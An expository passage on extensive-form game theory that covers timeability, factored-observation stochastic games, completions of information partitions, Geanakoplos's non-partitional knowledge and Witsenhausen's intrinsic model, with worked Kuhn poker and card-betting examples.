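Jakobsen and colleagues recommend treating timeability like perfect recall, as a condition theorists can impose where it is useful. They do not intend this as a criticism of the extensive form. But they also argue that a game without an exact timetable cannot model any real situation, which seems too strong. The coin game is a good approximation to its randomly timed version, where the clock is worth half a cent if the prize is a dollar. A job candidate who does not know when the employer began looking is in a similar position. The objection is much stronger for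 games that need the longest timetables, because nobody could play even a close approximation to them.

### What players know when they are not moving

A classical partition covers only a player's own decision nodes, so it does not determine when the player learned something. Kovarik and Lisy (2019) point out in *Problems with the EFG formalism* that this is strange if taken literally, because each player would enter the room only for their own turn, hear from a referee what had happened, act and leave again.

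Programs that search during play need to know which information is public, and this is hard to recover from a classical game tree. One earlier method treats a player as learning nothing between their own action and their next information set. In Kuhn poker, this would mean that Player 2 does not know their own card until Player 1 has checked or bet. Kovarik and Lisy applied the method to a hand of limit Texas hold'em with no folds or raises. They expected 12 public states but found five, which did not match the betting rounds.

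Different games can share one classical tree, so no method can always recover from the tree what players know when they are not acting. For example, Kuhn poker has the same tree whether or not the dealer secretly shows Player 2 the opponent's card after Player 2's last decision.

Information can also be known to everyone without being public. If the dealer privately showed each player the third card, both would know it, but neither would know that the other did. Turning it face up would make it public. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a traveller whose friend would gladly collect them from the airport. Each may know the other's wishes, but unless they have talked about it, the traveller should probably take a taxi.

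Their solution is the *factored-observation stochastic game*. It modifies a model from multi-agent reinforcement learning, a field in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Play repeats these steps:

1. The game is in some world state, and one or more players choose actions.
2. The state and the actions determine the players' rewards and the probabilities of the next state.
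3. Each player receives a private observation, and everyone receives the same public observation.

In Kuhn poker, Player 1's private observation of the deal might be "Queen", while the public observation is only that the dealer has dealt. When Player 1 checks, the public observation is "check" and there is no private observation.

A player's information state is the list of their own actions and all their observations so far. Two histories belong to the same information set if they produce the same list. This rule applies at every node, whoever is moving. Grouping histories by public observations alone gives the public states. In Kuhn poker, players make decisions in four of these: at the opening, after a check, after a bet, and after a check and a bet. Each contains six nodes, one for each deal.

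Kovařík and colleagues prove that writing out every possible history of a factored-observation game produces a tree with perfect recall. Deleting what players know outside their own turns then gives a classical game that has perfect recall and is exactly timeable. Conversely, every classical game with both properties comes from some factored-observation game, though dummy chance moves may have to be added first to fill gaps in the timing. Games like the coin game cannot arise this way because every player receives an observation after every step, even an empty one, and can therefore count the steps.

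### Completing a classical tree

A classical game tree leaves the players' information partitions incomplete, so one has to choose how to complete them. Battigalli and Bonanno single out the finest completion that meets their conditions. The choice of completion can change the answers to ordinary questions about a game.

Suppose Player 1 covers a coin, Player 2 guesses whether it shows heads or tails, and Player 1 then makes a final choice, knowing both the coin and the guess. Player 2 has no further moves, so each of Player 1's four final nodes starts a subgame. The original tree is consistent with the finest completion of Player 2's information partition, in which Player 2 sees the coin after guessing and knows which subgame play has reached. It is also consistent with the coarsest, in which Player 2 knows only their own guess.

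Players who reach a subgame may not know that they have reached it, although game theorists often assume they do. The coin example shows that this can happen under some completions, but Battigalli and Bonanno prove that under the finest completion it is common knowledge that the subgame has been reached. The difference matters when players can renegotiate during a game, because a group can hardly agree to change its plans if its members do not all know that the change would benefit them.

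A theorist can include the missing information in the classical model by adding nodes where a player has only one available action. If three players watch a die roll, each player gets such a node after each of the six results, and these 18 nodes record what each player has seen. Battigalli and Bonanno remark that hardly anyone draws trees this way. They also mention that adding such nodes can change the predictions of one refinement of Nash equilibrium, by Sanford Grossman and Motty Perry. For most other purposes the classical tree is enough, because strategies and payoffs depend only on what players know when they choose.

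### People who do not have partitions

The models so far assume that players draw every conclusion their observations allow. In *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (2021, first circulated in 1989), Geanakoplos doubts that people do this. He writes that economists model everyone as Sherlock Holmes, who once solved a case by noticing that a dog had not barked, though most people are more like Dr Watson and would miss such a clue.

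In one of his examples, a decaying ozone layer would emit gamma rays, which scientists would notice and investigate, discovering the decay. If there were no rays, they might never think to look for them and would remain unsure whether the layer was decaying. The scientists can therefore rule out an intact layer when it is decaying, but cannot rule out decay when the layer is intact, which violates the symmetry that a partition requires.

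Geanakoplos replaces the partition with a rule P that assigns to each state of the world the set of states the person considers possible in that state. The person takes this set at face value and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff.

Such errors can be harmless. Suppose Player 1 holds the Queen in Kuhn poker and faces a bet from an equilibrium player, who is three times as likely to hold the King as the Jack. Player 2 always winces on seeing the Jack, and Player 1 notices a wince but not its absence. After a wince, Player 1 calls and wins 2. Otherwise Player 1 still thinks the Jack has probability 1/4, so folding and calling seem equally good. If Player 1 folds, the average is

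1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × (−1) = −1/4,

and if Player 1 calls, it is −1. Player 1 would also average −1 without ever seeing a wince.

When there are two possible signals, a player who fails to notice a missing one can lose money. Suppose one card from a deck of two Jacks, three Queens and two Kings lies face down, and a player may bet a chip at even odds that it is a Queen. One helper coughs unless the card is a King, and another taps the table unless it is a Jack. The player understands each signal but does not notice when one is missing.

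| Card | Signals | Cards the player thinks possible | Value the player sees in betting | Actual result of betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | cough | Jack, Queen | 3/5 − 2/5 = 1/5 | −1 |
| Queen | cough and tap | Queen | 1 | 1 |
| King | tap | Queen, King | 3/5 − 2/5 = 1/5 | −1 |

In one of Geanakoplos's examples, more information leaves a player worse off. The player always bets and loses an average of 1/7 of a chip. Without the extra information, the player would see that a Queen has probability 3/7 and decline the bet.

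He proves that a person never does worse with P than with a coarser partition if P meets three conditions. The person must always consider the true state possible. Whenever they know something, they must know it in every state they consider possible. Any two of their sets of possibilities must either have nothing in common or be nested, with one containing the other. If any condition fails, there is some decision in which the extra information hurts. The sets in the wince example are nested, but {Jack, Queen} and {Queen, King} overlap without either containing the other.

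The last condition holds, for example, for someone who always remembers a list of facts in the same order, up to some point. It fails for someone who gets two reports and remembers only the good ones, because they may remember only the first on one day and only the second on another.

The classical reply, which Geanakoplos accepts, is that players who understood their own errors would correct them. The card player is in a different state of mind for each card, so a player who thought about this would know exactly which card it was. An information partition therefore describes a player who understands how their information arises. This suits a poker program, which assigns every position to one stored information set, but it idealises people.

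Geanakoplos shows that people with a common prior cannot agree to disagree, or bet against each other in equilibrium, even under conditions weaker than a partition. But his conditions for both results still require people to consider the true state possible. Battigalli and Generoso's model of memory also allows for people who remember something that did not happen and rule out what did. No information partition can represent such people, because in a partition a player at any node considers that node possible.

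### Games without a tree

A tree also requires an order of moves, even when the moves are simultaneous, as in matching pennies. In 1971 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen proposed a model that starts from information rather than from a fixed order, and Heymann and colleagues have adapted it to games.

One model has an agent for each decision, so a player who decides twice has two agents. A *configuration* combines a state of nature, such as a deal of the cards, with one action for every agent. In finite games, each agent's information amounts to a partition of the configurations, and the agent's strategy must choose the same action for every configuration in a cell.

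Suppose A chooses top or bottom and B chooses left or right, which gives four configurations. If neither observes the other, each has one cell containing all four, and there is no order to specify. If A observes B's choice, A's partition has one cell for left and one for right, so B must have moved earlier. If each observed the other's choice, no order would work. A might plan to choose top exactly when B chooses left, and B might plan to choose left exactly when A chooses bottom, and no configuration would fit both plans. Witsenhausen therefore needed a further condition, called causality, to ensure that the agents can act in some order.

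Kuhn poker needs three agents in this form, one for Player 1's opening action, one for Player 2's action, and one for Player 1's second action. With six deals and two actions per agent, there are 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 configurations. Player 2's partition has six cells, one for each combination of Player 2's card and Player 1's opening action, and these match Player 2's six information sets.

Player 1's second agent has 12 cells, but only the three that follow a check and a bet involve a real decision. The other nine exist because every agent has an action in every configuration, even after the hand has ended. The tree has 30 endings and omits these meaningless choices, so it describes poker more compactly. Witsenhausen's form is better suited to simultaneous decisions and to choices from a continuous range. Heymann and colleagues used it to prove their version of Kuhn's theorem, defining perfect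 recall by what each agent knows about the same player's earlier agents.
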